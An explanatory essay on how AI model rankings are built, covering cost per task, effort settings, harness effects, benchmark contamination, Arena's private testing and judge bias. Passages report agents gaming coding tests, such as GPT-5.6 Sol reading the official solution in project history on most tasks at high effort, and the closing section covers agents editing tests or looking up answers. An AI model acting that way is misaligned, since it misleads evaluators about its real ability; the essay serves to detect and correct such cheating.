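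Competitors that never change, called *anchors*, partly solve this problem. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, compares each new model only with the same 20 anchor models and fits its rating separately, so adding or removing other new models can't change it. The human-written bots in CodeClash and StarSkirmish serve a similar purpose, and also show how the models compare with people.

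A single anchor isn't enough, because doing well against one opponent can be a narrow skill. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly modified Core War programs to beat one opponent. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but each one alone beat only about 28% of them. When new programs had to beat all their predecessors instead, they gradually did better against human-written programs that weren't used in training. Without those outside opponents, Kumar and colleagues couldn't have told whether the programs were improving in general or only getting better at beating one another.

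Chess programs show the same problem. *CHSM8* (2026) rated one of its own models at 1,890 from games against a weakened version of the chess engine Stockfish. Two rival programs got 2,001 and 2,021 by the same method, so the model should have scored only about a third of the points against them, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. A Bradley-Terry fit to all 64,746 games moved it above both rivals. One number per program still couldn't explain all the results, so *CHSM8* warns that the error bars are too narrow.

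Even with good anchors, a rating only shows which opponents a model can beat. In *AAAWorld*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Elo rating, but testers scored its games, on average, at 48% of the quality of the commercial originals. On their scale, anything below 50% means "clearly below similar games".

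## How should cost, time and effort enter a ranking?

On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the top three models scored within three points of one another, but the first cost nearly eight times as much per task as the third. A ranking needs a measure of cost to reflect that difference, but the most familiar one, price per token, is a poor choice.

### Why the price per token misleads

Developers publish prices per million tokens, but a customer's bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses, which varies a lot. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort settings on four benchmarks. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest, although the price per token stayed the same.

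An agent's cost also grows faster than its number of steps. A model has no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole history each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, 20 steps require 210,000 tokens of input and 40 steps require 820,000. In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's calls per task nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, and its input charges grew by a factor of about 3.5, from $0.17 to $0.60.

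For the same reason, switching reasoning off can cost more than leaving it on. On tasks it could solve at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

Providers usually charge less for *cached* input, which is input they have recently processed. Since an agent's input is mostly repeated history, this discount can matter more than the headline price. Models also divide text into tokens differently. If a document is 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another, reading it costs 30% more with the second model at the same price per token. Artificial Analysis measures speed in the tokens of one OpenAI tokeniser, but the prices it lists generally refer to each model's own tokens, so multiplying the two mixes units.

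To summarise a price list in one figure, Artificial Analysis calculates a *blended price*, which assumes seven cached input tokens and two new ones for every output token. Suppose a model costs $0.50 per million cached input tokens, $5 per million new ones and $25 per million output tokens. Its blended price is

$$\frac{7 \times 0.50 + 2 \times 5 + 1 \times 25}{10} = \$3.85$$

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead assumes three input tokens for every output token and no caching, which would give the same model a blended price of $10. Neither price accounts for how many tokens the model needs to complete a task.

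### Cost, time and tokens per task

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis began to report three measures for each model: the average cost, time and number of output tokens per task of its Intelligence Index. At first it divided the total for the whole index by the number of tasks. Its current definition of cost per task by Artificial Analysis averages the cost within each test first, then applies the index weights:

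$$\text{cost per task} = \sum_b w_b \frac{C_b}{n_b}$$

Here $C_b$ is the cost of running test $b$, $n_b$ is its number of tasks, and $w_b$ is its weight in the index. The change makes a big difference because two question-and-answer tests account for about 78% of the index's tasks but only 25% of its weight. If each question cost $0.05 and each task on the other tests cost $12, the plain average would be $2.73 and the weighted average $9.01. The tests have also changed since June, so the $1.78 per task that Artificial Analysis reported then for Claude Opus 4.8 can't be compared with October's $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5.

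The calculation uses the token counts that providers report. For the caching discount, Artificial Analysis uses live measurements of how often each model's input typically gets it, because the rate in a single test run might be unusual.

Time per task covers only the time a model spends generating tokens. In June it ranged from 1.5 minutes for Grok 4.3 at high effort to 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at max. Claude Opus 4.8 took 6.4 minutes. Sonnet 4.6 cost less per task than Opus 4.8 but took about twice as long because it used more output tokens. Ranking by cost can therefore give a different order from ranking by time, even among one company's models.

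### What the last few points cost

The next table shows four results that Artificial Analysis published on 27 October 2026, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task | Cost of each extra point over the row above | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 | – | 35.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 | $0.015 | 43.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 | $2.49 | 9.1 |
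| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 | $3.80 | 5.8 |

None of these four beats another on both score and cost. Economists call a set like this a *Pareto frontier*. Any entry that costs more than another and scores no higher is off the frontier, and a buyer who cares only about score and cost can ignore it. Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort is off the frontier because it cost $13.04 per task and scored lower than Opus 5.5.

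Adding GPT-6.1 Terra at max effort to the table would probably remove one of the four models already there, Opus 5.5 at low effort. Terra was among the ten highest-scoring models and cost $0.96 per task, so it almost certainly scores higher and costs less than Opus 5.5 at that setting.

Most entries are off the frontier on other tests too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated organisation, 6 of 20 combinations of model and effort were on the frontier. The agent's cost per successful run ranged from $0.38 for DeepSeek 4.1 at low effort to $14.67 for GPT-6 Astra at max.

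Price changes can alter the frontier even when the models stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. When they drew the frontiers using tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on three of the eight rather than one. A claim about value for money should therefore give the dates of both the prices and the test.

Kapoor and colleagues also apply a stricter standard. A buyer can split tasks between two models or leave some undone, so a model should beat any such mixture at the same cost. Opus 5.5 at low effort fails this test. For the same $0.98 per task, a buyer could give GPT-6.1 Sol 77% of the tasks and skip the rest, for an average score of 42 instead of Opus's 35. GPT-6 Astra barely passes, because a mixture of Sol and Opus 5.5 at max effort would score 56.7 for the same $6.24 per task. The published scores are rounded, so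 Astra's 0.3-point lead isn't certain.

### Points per dollar

Dividing score by cost is a poor way to rank models, because a model can come first with a very low score if it is cheap enough. In the table, this ratio would put Opus 5.5 at low effort far ahead of GPT-6 Astra, although Astra scores 22 points more. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task, or 1,100 points per dollar, compared with 31 points per dollar for Opus 4.8. A model that scored 1 at a hundredth of a cent per task would get 10,000 points per dollar.

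Using the ratio assumes that points can be added up, but running a model twice on a task it can't do is no substitute for running a capable model once. The ratio also depends on where the score's zero is, so it is meaningless for Elo ratings, whose zero is arbitrary.

A better approach is to weigh a model's cost against the value of a finished task. Suppose a finished task is worth $V$, an unfinished one is worth nothing, and the index score is roughly the share $s$ of tasks that a model finishes at cost $c$ per task. The best model for the buyer is then the one with the highest $sV - c$. With the October figures, no model is worth using if a finished task is worth less than $2.31. GPT-6.1 Sol is the best choice from there to about $250, GPT-6 Astra from about $250 to $380, and Opus 5.5 at max effort above that.

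Rounding makes the upper two limits rough. If Astra's true lead over Sol were 3 points instead of 2, it would start to be worth its extra cost at about $166. If a failure does damage, the buyer should add the cost of that damage to $V$ when choosing between models, which favours the expensive ones. A hospital and a student could therefore rightly choose different models from the same table.

### When more effort doesn't raise the score

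A higher effort setting costs more but doesn't always improve results. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models on nine benchmarks, and the higher setting did no better in 21 of the 36 comparisons. In their abstract, they describe this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, the lower setting would still win about half of the untied comparisons by chance, and any ties would add to the count. The result is good evidence that more reasoning didn't reliably help these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, but it doesn't show that more reasoning made their results worse.

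On FrontierCode, the coding benchmark run by the AI company Cognition, Claude Opus 5 scored highest at medium effort in July 2026. According to SitePoint, it scored 53.4% on the main set of 100 tasks and 63.6% on the extended set at medium effort, while high effort used roughly twice the computation and scored about 53% and 63%. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Extended* also lists the 63.6% score at medium effort. Claude Opus 5.5 also did best at medium effort, scoring 54.6% on the main set, according to data LLM Reference took from Cognition in October.

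A difference of less than half a point between medium and high is too small to count as a decline. Cognition runs every task five times at each effort setting (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). If a task's score typically varied by 30 percentage points between runs, the average of 500 runs would have a standard error of 1.3 points from that variation alone. The results are still useful because they show that effort above medium added little or nothing to the score at twice the price.

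Cognition then reports each model at whichever setting scored best. This is fair to a model that does worse at max effort, but the best score may be partly due to luck. If all five of a model's settings were equally good, the highest of the five scores would be about 1.5 points too high on average. Reporting the best setting also means that "Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode" refers to medium effort in Cognition's figures for version 1.1 and to max effort in Artificial Analysis' results for version 2.0.

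The evidence from Sun and colleagues is similar. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench 2.1, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. However, each task ran only once per setting, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than half the time. When they repeated another benchmark four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict. They have firmer evidence on cost, with the highest setting costing up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every setting.

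Part of the apparent benefit of more effort can also come from an agent looking up the answer more often. In one coding benchmark, the project's history contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

Other tests show large, real gains from higher effort. In *CoworkerBench*, Opus 5.5's pass rate was 26.3 percentage points higher at its highest effort than at low, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 13.5 points higher. The biggest gains often come from moving up from the lowest setting. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis in particle physics, ran Opus 5.5 three times at each of four settings on one task. No run at low effort scored above 11% of an expert's analysis, while the averages at medium, high and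 max were 36%, 49% and 38%. The medium runs ranged from 8% to 89%, so three runs per setting are too few to show which of the upper three settings is best. The max runs cost $69 each on average, compared with $34 at medium.

A lower effort setting doesn't always save tokens, because failed runs use tokens too. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 9,741 at medium, counting failed runs.

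Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and moving up only after a check shows that the attempt has failed. On every model and benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest effort. With a reliable check, it could hardly do worse, because the highest effort is still available as a last resort. The more informative result is that the total cost was lower for most of the proprietary models. The method works well for code with good tests, but it's less useful for a legal memo, where an expert may need an hour to find out that an attempt has failed.

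### Equal turns, equal time or equal money

Contest organizers can try to remove these differences by giving every model the same budget of turns, time or money, but which of these they limit can decide the winner. Suppose three models would all finish a task without a limit.

| | Turns | Time | Cost | Limit of 30 turns | Limit of 30 minutes | Limit of $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 20 | 40 min | $10.00 | Finishes | Runs out | Runs out |
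| Elm | 90 | 15 min | $9.00 | Runs out | Finishes | Runs out |
| Pine | 60 | 60 min | $1.20 | Runs out | Runs out | Finishes |

A limit on turns favours models like Oak, which reason for a long time and then do a lot in one step, and it doesn't penalise a high effort setting. CodeClash allowed 30 turns per round, and Artificial Analysis allows 50 on AutomationBench-AA and 500 on AA-Briefcase. Turns are easy to count, and the limit is the same on every day and every server, but hardly any customers care how many turns a job takes.

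Giving every model the same amount of time, as StarSkirmish does with an hour each, favours models like Elm that generate tokens quickly and don't deliberate for long. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of 34 large technical projects, such as rebuilding the version-control program Git in another programming language, with up to 20 hours for each. All the models run at maximum effort, and the leaderboard also reports average cost and time. This combination is sensible because readers can see whether a high-scoring model also cost far more than the others.

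Giving every model the same budget favors cheap models like Pine. Opus 5.5 at max effort costs $10.04 for one task, which would pay for seven attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol. The extra attempts help more if someone can pick out a correct one and if the model doesn't make the same mistake every time. A company could also improve its model's rank by discounting it, even below cost.

Some tests set several limits at once. Artificial Analysis used to run Terminal-Bench Hard with at most 100 steps, two hours and a million input tokens per attempt. Agents reached the step limit before the time limit. The company says these limits mostly stopped models that were stuck in a loop and made no consistent difference to performance. Such loose limits keep down the cost of testing but don't equalise the steps, time or tokens that models use.

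Any budget favours some models over others, so the choice should depend on what is scarce for the user, such as time when someone is waiting for an answer or money when ten thousand jobs can run overnight. Organisers who can afford it should test several budgets and publish the scores at each one.

### Why time is hard to measure

The time an agent takes is roughly

$$T = n\,t_{\text{first}} + \frac{N_{\text{out}}}{v} + T_{\text{tools}}$$

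where $n$ is the number of calls, $t_{\text{first}}$ is the wait for the first token of each reply, $N_{\text{out}}$ is the number of output tokens, $v$ is the speed at which they arrive, and $T_{\text{tools}}$ is the time spent running programs. Artificial Analysis' time per task includes only the second term.

Only some of these quantities are properties of the model. An agent that makes 40 calls, waits 2 seconds for each and produces 30,000 tokens at 60 per second takes about 10 minutes, not counting tools. If the provider's servers are busy and generation speed halves, the same work takes 18 minutes. Under a 15-minute limit, the model would fail only when the servers were busy. An open-weight model also has no single speed, because different companies can run it on different hardware.

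The test itself can slow the models down. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of agents in parallel and warn that providers' rate limits may have made their timings unrepresentative. Organizers of timed contests should therefore test the models in random order at different times of day, or pause the clock while a request is waiting.

### How quickly does a given score get cheaper?

A comparison of cost also goes out of date, and estimates of how quickly differ widely. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices, for 3,208 models, with capability estimates from a latent-trait model like Epoch AI's. If researchers simply follow the price of each model after its release, they find a fall of about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But new models usually arrive at about the same price as the models they surpass, so this method misses most of the improvement in what customers get for their money.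 Zhu instead fitted

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t$$

where $p$ is the price per token, $\theta$ is a model's capability, $\beta$ is how much more a capable model costs, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of month $t$. The change in $\delta_t$ is the change in price at constant capability. By this measure, prices fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average price of the models on sale actually rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models. It was also uneven. Two months in 2025 account for half of it, and between January and July 2026 the index didn't fall.

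These figures come from Zhu's revision of November 2026. The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* gave a fall of 0.73 and reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Zhu has since dropped the prices for August 2026, which came from a different kind of source, and withdrawn the claim about completed tasks. For that claim, Zhu had applied token counts that Artificial Analysis measured once, in summer 2026, to all the earlier months. The revised data can't show whether the price per completed task rose or fell.

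Zhu's check for contaminated benchmarks matters for capability rankings in general. Six of the ten benchmarks that keep the capability scale comparable over time showed patterns consistent with contamination. Leaving them out hardly changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.998), but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price by 0.40 and 0.51 under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error. Under the third, which produced the main estimate, the reduction was 0.17, with an interval that included zero.

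The price index depends on the distances between models. Capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 give the same order as 1, 2 and 6, but they imply a very different price for each extra unit of capability. So even if removing suspect tests leaves the order unchanged, the gaps between models may still be wrong.

Zhu reports that Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimated a much faster decline than Zhu's estimate. In September 2026, they put the fall in the cost of reaching a given level of performance at about 13-fold (92%) a year since 2023. They used the cheapest way to reach each level, across models, effort settings and token budgets, whereas Zhu's main index covers models throughout the market and counts tokens instead of completed work. The two estimates also cover different years.

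Looking only at the cheapest models doesn't close the gap. Among models above the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025, the lowest price per token in Zhu's data fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The rest of the difference must come from the period, the choice of performance levels and the number of tokens per task, which can rise or fall. Reasoning models use more tokens, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives this as one reason why it found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell closer to tenfold than a thousandfold a year. But a buyer who can choose among effort settings may find one that reaches the same score with fewer tokens. Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, too few to resolve this.

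The top-ranked model can be very expensive even while prices fall. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how a fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper, while reasoning models do better the more their users spend. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of matching Opus 5.5's score of 58 would fall to Sol's $1.27 in about ten months. At Zhu's rate, if it applied to whole tasks, that would take about four years.

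## How much of a rank belongs to the model itself?

A model can move up or down a ranking without changing. Its score also depends on the harness that runs it, whether the test's answers have leaked, how closely its developer trained or selected it for that test, and who judges the results.

### One model in two harnesses

In the SWE-Duel bug-hiding tournament, Claude Opus 4.8 came second with the simple harness mini-swe-agent and eighth with Claude Code. Minn and colleagues give the two versions Bradley-Terry ratings of +2.46 and −1.41. These ratings use natural logarithms, so the gap of 3.87 implies that the mini-swe-agent version would win 98% of its matches against the Claude Code version.

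The two versions were much closer in the turns they won. Each played 300 turns, of which the first won 174 (58%) and the second 142 (47%). But a match has 30 turns, and winning it by one turn counts as much as winning it by ten. The first version therefore won eight matches and lost two, while the second won two, drew two and lost six. When Minn and colleagues rated individual turns instead of matches, the gap shrank to 0.40, which gives the first version about a 60% chance of winning a turn against the second. Even the 95% intervals for the match ratings overlap slightly.

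Almost all of the 32-turn difference came from the 15 tasks that each version wrote. Opponents failed the tasks written with mini-swe-agent 41 times and those written with Claude Code 11 times, but a few very hard tasks could account for this. GLM-5.2, trying each task once, failed 4 of the 15 mini-swe-agent tasks and 1 of the 15 Claude Code tasks. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

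Minn and colleagues also had each of three other models play against itself in different harnesses. The models won 52% of their turns with mini-swe-agent, 50% with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 48% with Claude Code, but this tournament was too small to detect differences below about 20 percentage points. None of the three models used its own developer's harness, so the results can't show whether Opus 4.8 has a particular problem with Claude Code.

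In CodeClash, changing the harness made little difference. Yang and colleagues moved three models from mini-swe-agent to SWE-agent and had them climb both ladders of human-written programs again. Four of the six scores stayed the same, and the other two rose by one and two ranks. SWE-agent adds an editor, a file viewer and a code search tool to the command line, but the models rarely used the viewer or the search tool. Yang and colleagues think this is because the codebases were small enough to explore with ordinary commands.

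So the models probably worked in much the same way in both CodeClash harnesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic designed the instructions and tools of Codex CLI and Claude Code around their own models. The scoring also differs. A ladder score is the best of several runs, so one bad run doesn't lower it, while SWE-Duel's match ratings convert a modest lead in turns into a huge lead in rating. Inventing a well-hidden bug may also depend more on the harness's instructions than improving a game bot does, but nobody has tested this.

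### Harness effects on ordinary coding tasks

Most studies find only small differences in accuracy between harnesses when models only have to solve tasks. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same 80 private tasks, each in its developer's harness and in a neutral one. Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

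The average for Opus 4.8 may combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness did 9 percentage points worse on 61 tasks from software projects and 24 points better on 19 programming-contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the effects. If they are real, a benchmark's mix of tasks can determine which harness looks better.

A study at Shandong University tested five models in three harnesses. Dickson (2026) reports in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* that, on the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the result on 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same setup also altered the result on 13%. With only one run per harness, a reader could easily mistake luck for a harness effect.

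The effect on cost and token use is much larger. In the Shandong study, the same model's cost per task varied by up to a factor of three. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) compared two models in three harnesses and found that pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, while tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

A few percentage points can still change the order of the best models. Ramp, a business-software company, tested models in their developers' harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. The next table shows the three largest and three smallest losses from switching to the generic harness, as listed in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026).

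| Model | Developer's harness | Generic harness | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Terra beats Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points in the first column and loses by 10.6 in the second. The first result is useful to a customer who plans to use OpenAI's own harness, and the second to someone building a new product around a bare model.

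micjm concludes that more capable models depend less on their own harness. The table gives only weak support for this, because Muse Wonder and Terra have nearly the same score on the Intelligence Index (41 and 42) but very different losses. The developer may matter more. Both OpenAI models lost almost 10 points, while neither Anthropic model lost more than half a point. There is some evidence for micjm's view among OpenAI's older models, though. In Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT models did better in Codex CLI than in a bare command-line harness, and the gap was 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the later GPT-5.4.

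Harness effects can be much larger outside coding. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test in one setup and 100% in another.

### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis has a separate ranking, the Coding Agent Index, for combinations of model and harness. It gives equal weight to three tests: changing open-source software, working at a command line, and answering questions about how a codebase works. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology* defines each row as an "agent variant, not a model", and a different effort setting gets its own row. *Coding Agent Benchmarks* listed 65 variants for version 2.1, from November 2026.

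The top row of such a list shows which combination works best, but not whether the model or the harness deserves the credit. For that, Artificial Analysis also runs two models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, in many harnesses at maximum effort. It serves GLM-5.3-Flash on its own hardware, so differences between hosting companies don't affect most of that model's results. (Cognition's Devin CLI is an exception, because it runs both models on Cognition's hosting.)

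This is a good way to compare harnesses, but the results may not apply to the models at the top of the ranking. Luna had one of the two largest losses in Ramp's test. If weaker models do depend more on their harness, a comparison that uses Luna will exaggerate how much the harness matters for a model like Fable 5.2.

Sometimes, as in the tests of Fable 5.1, a second model finishes a task that the first one refuses, and Artificial Analysis scores the finished attempt like any other. If a refusal ends the attempt, the attempt scores zero. Artificial Analysis reports how often refusals end attempts, so readers can work out the most that refusals could have lowered a model's score. If they end 2% of attempts, they can't have lowered it by more than 2 points.

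### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after software engineers had removed flawed problems from the original SWE-bench, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark.

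Progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the report didn't describe.

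That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If every problem except these could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only 3 points above the best model's score.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that the software project had added this parameter around version 4.1, which the model had apparently learned in training.

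OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns, looking for signs that they had memorized it. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers while asking, so a separate AI judge checked the strongest examples to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points each gained as a result, so nobody can correct the old ranking by subtracting the effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may also have had a strategic reason for retiring the benchmark, because a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better. But OpenAI also exposed its own model, and anyone can check the faulty tests.

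OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation on 8 July (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%, so some must have been passable, either because their tests accepted incomplete work or because models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

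### What private tests fix

Keeping the tasks private prevents a model from memorizing them in training, and OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. But the answers can still be public. The 132 unreleased FrontierCode tasks in the Coding Agent Index come from real open-source projects, so an agent with internet access may be able to find the original change. Artificial Analysis therefore gives no credit when an agent looks it up.

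Private tests are also harder to check. OpenAI could find the faults in another company's benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, because the tasks were public. If 30% of a private benchmark were broken, outsiders would see only that scores had levelled off, and might think that models had stopped improving.

Testing a proprietary model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so the benchmark's owner has to trust the developer not to train on them. One compromise is to publish a sample of the tasks, as Artificial Analysis does for AA-Briefcase. Outsiders can judge the general quality of the tasks from the sample, but they would not notice a fault in a hidden task.

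### Training and choosing a model for one test

A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a test without using any of its questions. If practice on software faults makes the model better at programming in general, it deserves the higher rank. The rank is misleading only if the improvement disappears on different tasks, and a private test with the same format and style won't reveal that.

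Choosing among many versions of a model can have a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could privately test several versions on the voting site Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Luck alone would help a developer who did this. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest of their ratings would be about two standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 8 points, that is an error of 16 points, more than the gap between first and third place on Arena in March 2026. The error disappears if Arena discards the private votes and rates the released model on new ones. If the versions really differ, however, the winner is the one that Arena's voters like best, and it will keep its advantage in new votes even if it's no better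 at other work.

Meta's case also shows why the tested version has to be the released one. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, reached second place in April 2025, while the version people could download came 32nd.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena vote data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To test how useful such data could be, they trained a model with different amounts of it. The model's win rate on a set of Arena-like prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which they report as a 112% improvement. An AI model judged those answers, so the gain in human votes could be smaller.

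Arena's operators disputed the analysis, replying that it isn't unfair if one developer chooses to submit more versions than another, and that it makes no sense to publish scores for models the public can't use. The first point is a reasonable reply about fairness, but submitting more versions still gives a developer a statistical bonus. Publishing just the number of private versions would let readers estimate that bonus without revealing anything about the unreleased models.

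Arena did agree to change how it selects models for votes, and it has since made a correction for writing style the default in its rankings. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to companies, including model developers. This gives it a financial relationship with some of the companies whose models it ranks, which makes disclosure of private testing more important.

### People and models as judges

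Someone comparing two long answers may not have time to check the facts, and may prefer the one that is longer, friendlier or better formatted. Arena's correction adds the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, which removes the average advantage of these features from a model's score. This can correct too much, since some answers are longer because they are more complete.

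AI judges can share these preferences and may also favour answers that resemble their own. To reduce this bias in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one of the three decides each comparison, and each decides about a third of them.

Suppose each judge raises its own family's chance of winning from 50% to 62% against an equally good opponent. With Claude as the only judge, Claude models would gain about 85 Elo points over an equal rival. With the panel, the biases cancel when Claude plays GPT, because one judge favors each. But against an equally good model from Moonshot or DeepSeek, which have no judge on the panel, Claude would win 54% of the time and gain about 28 points.

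In the Coding Agent Index, GPT-6 Luna votes five times on each criterion for the questions about codebases. This reduces random mistakes, but any preference for OpenAI's models would appear in all five votes.

Random mistakes matter too, because they make models look closer than they are. AA-Briefcase now uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model called Crowd-BT, which in its standard form is

$$P(\text{judge prefers } i) = \eta P_{ij} + (1-\eta)(1-P_{ij})$$

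Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance that $i$'s work is better than $j$'s, and $\eta$ is how often the judge recognizes the better work. If $P_{ij}$ is 90% and the judge is right 80% of the time, $i$ wins only 74% of the comparisons. An ordinary fit would put the models 182 points apart instead of 382. Crowd-BT corrects for this, but not for a judge that favours one side.

Comparing an AI judge with people is a useful check, but detecting favouritism this way takes a lot of data. In CodeClash, GPT-5 judged the work of eight models, including itself, but people labelled only 100 of the same records, about a dozen per model. That is far too few to show whether GPT-5 was more lenient towards its own work. Yang and colleagues did remove the models' explanations before GPT-5 judged whether the edits were justified and tested, so that it wouldn't just accept the models' claims.

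Tests that run the code avoid this kind of favouritism. For example, whether a StarCraft bot wins doesn't depend on its author's writing style. But such tests can be wrong in other ways, as some were in SWE-bench Verified, and they don't measure everything that matters. Lu and colleagues cite METR experiments in which high-scoring models often wrote changes that passed the tests but that a project's maintainers wouldn't have accepted. FrontierCode therefore combines tests with a list of quality criteria, which again requires an AI judge.

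### Catching models that cheat

An agent with a command line can sometimes pass without doing the task, for example by changing the tests or finding a published solution. The Center for AI Safety warns that agents with an unrestricted command line can search a project's history for the original fix. A harness can therefore raise a model's score just by giving it access to the answer.

The Coding Agent Index uses automatic rules and AI judges to look for cheating. On FrontierCode, software searches the record of each attempt for signs that the agent found the original solution. Clear violations score zero, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviews the doubtful cases. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the full record of every attempt that passes. Agents may read documentation and install software. An agent that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its points.

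Artificial Analysis reports the share of attempts that would have passed but scored zero for cheating. This figure is useful because a model that copied an answer might also have been able to solve the task. Its zero correctly reflects that the result couldn't be trusted, but may understate its ability. The rates for FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench aren't comparable, because the rules and judges differ. Both AI judges are Claude models, so it would be worth having people check whether they treat all developers' models alike.

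### What a ranking should disclose

To separate the model's contribution from the rest, readers need different information for each possible cause.

| Possible cause | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Harness | Its version, tools and limits, and each leading model's score in one shared harness as well as its developer's |
| Luck | The number of runs and the results for each task |
| Leaks | When each task or its answer became public, with separate scores for public and private tasks |
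| Selection | The number of versions tested privately, and whether the ranked version is the released one |
| Judges | Who judged each result, and the ranking without judges from the model's own family |
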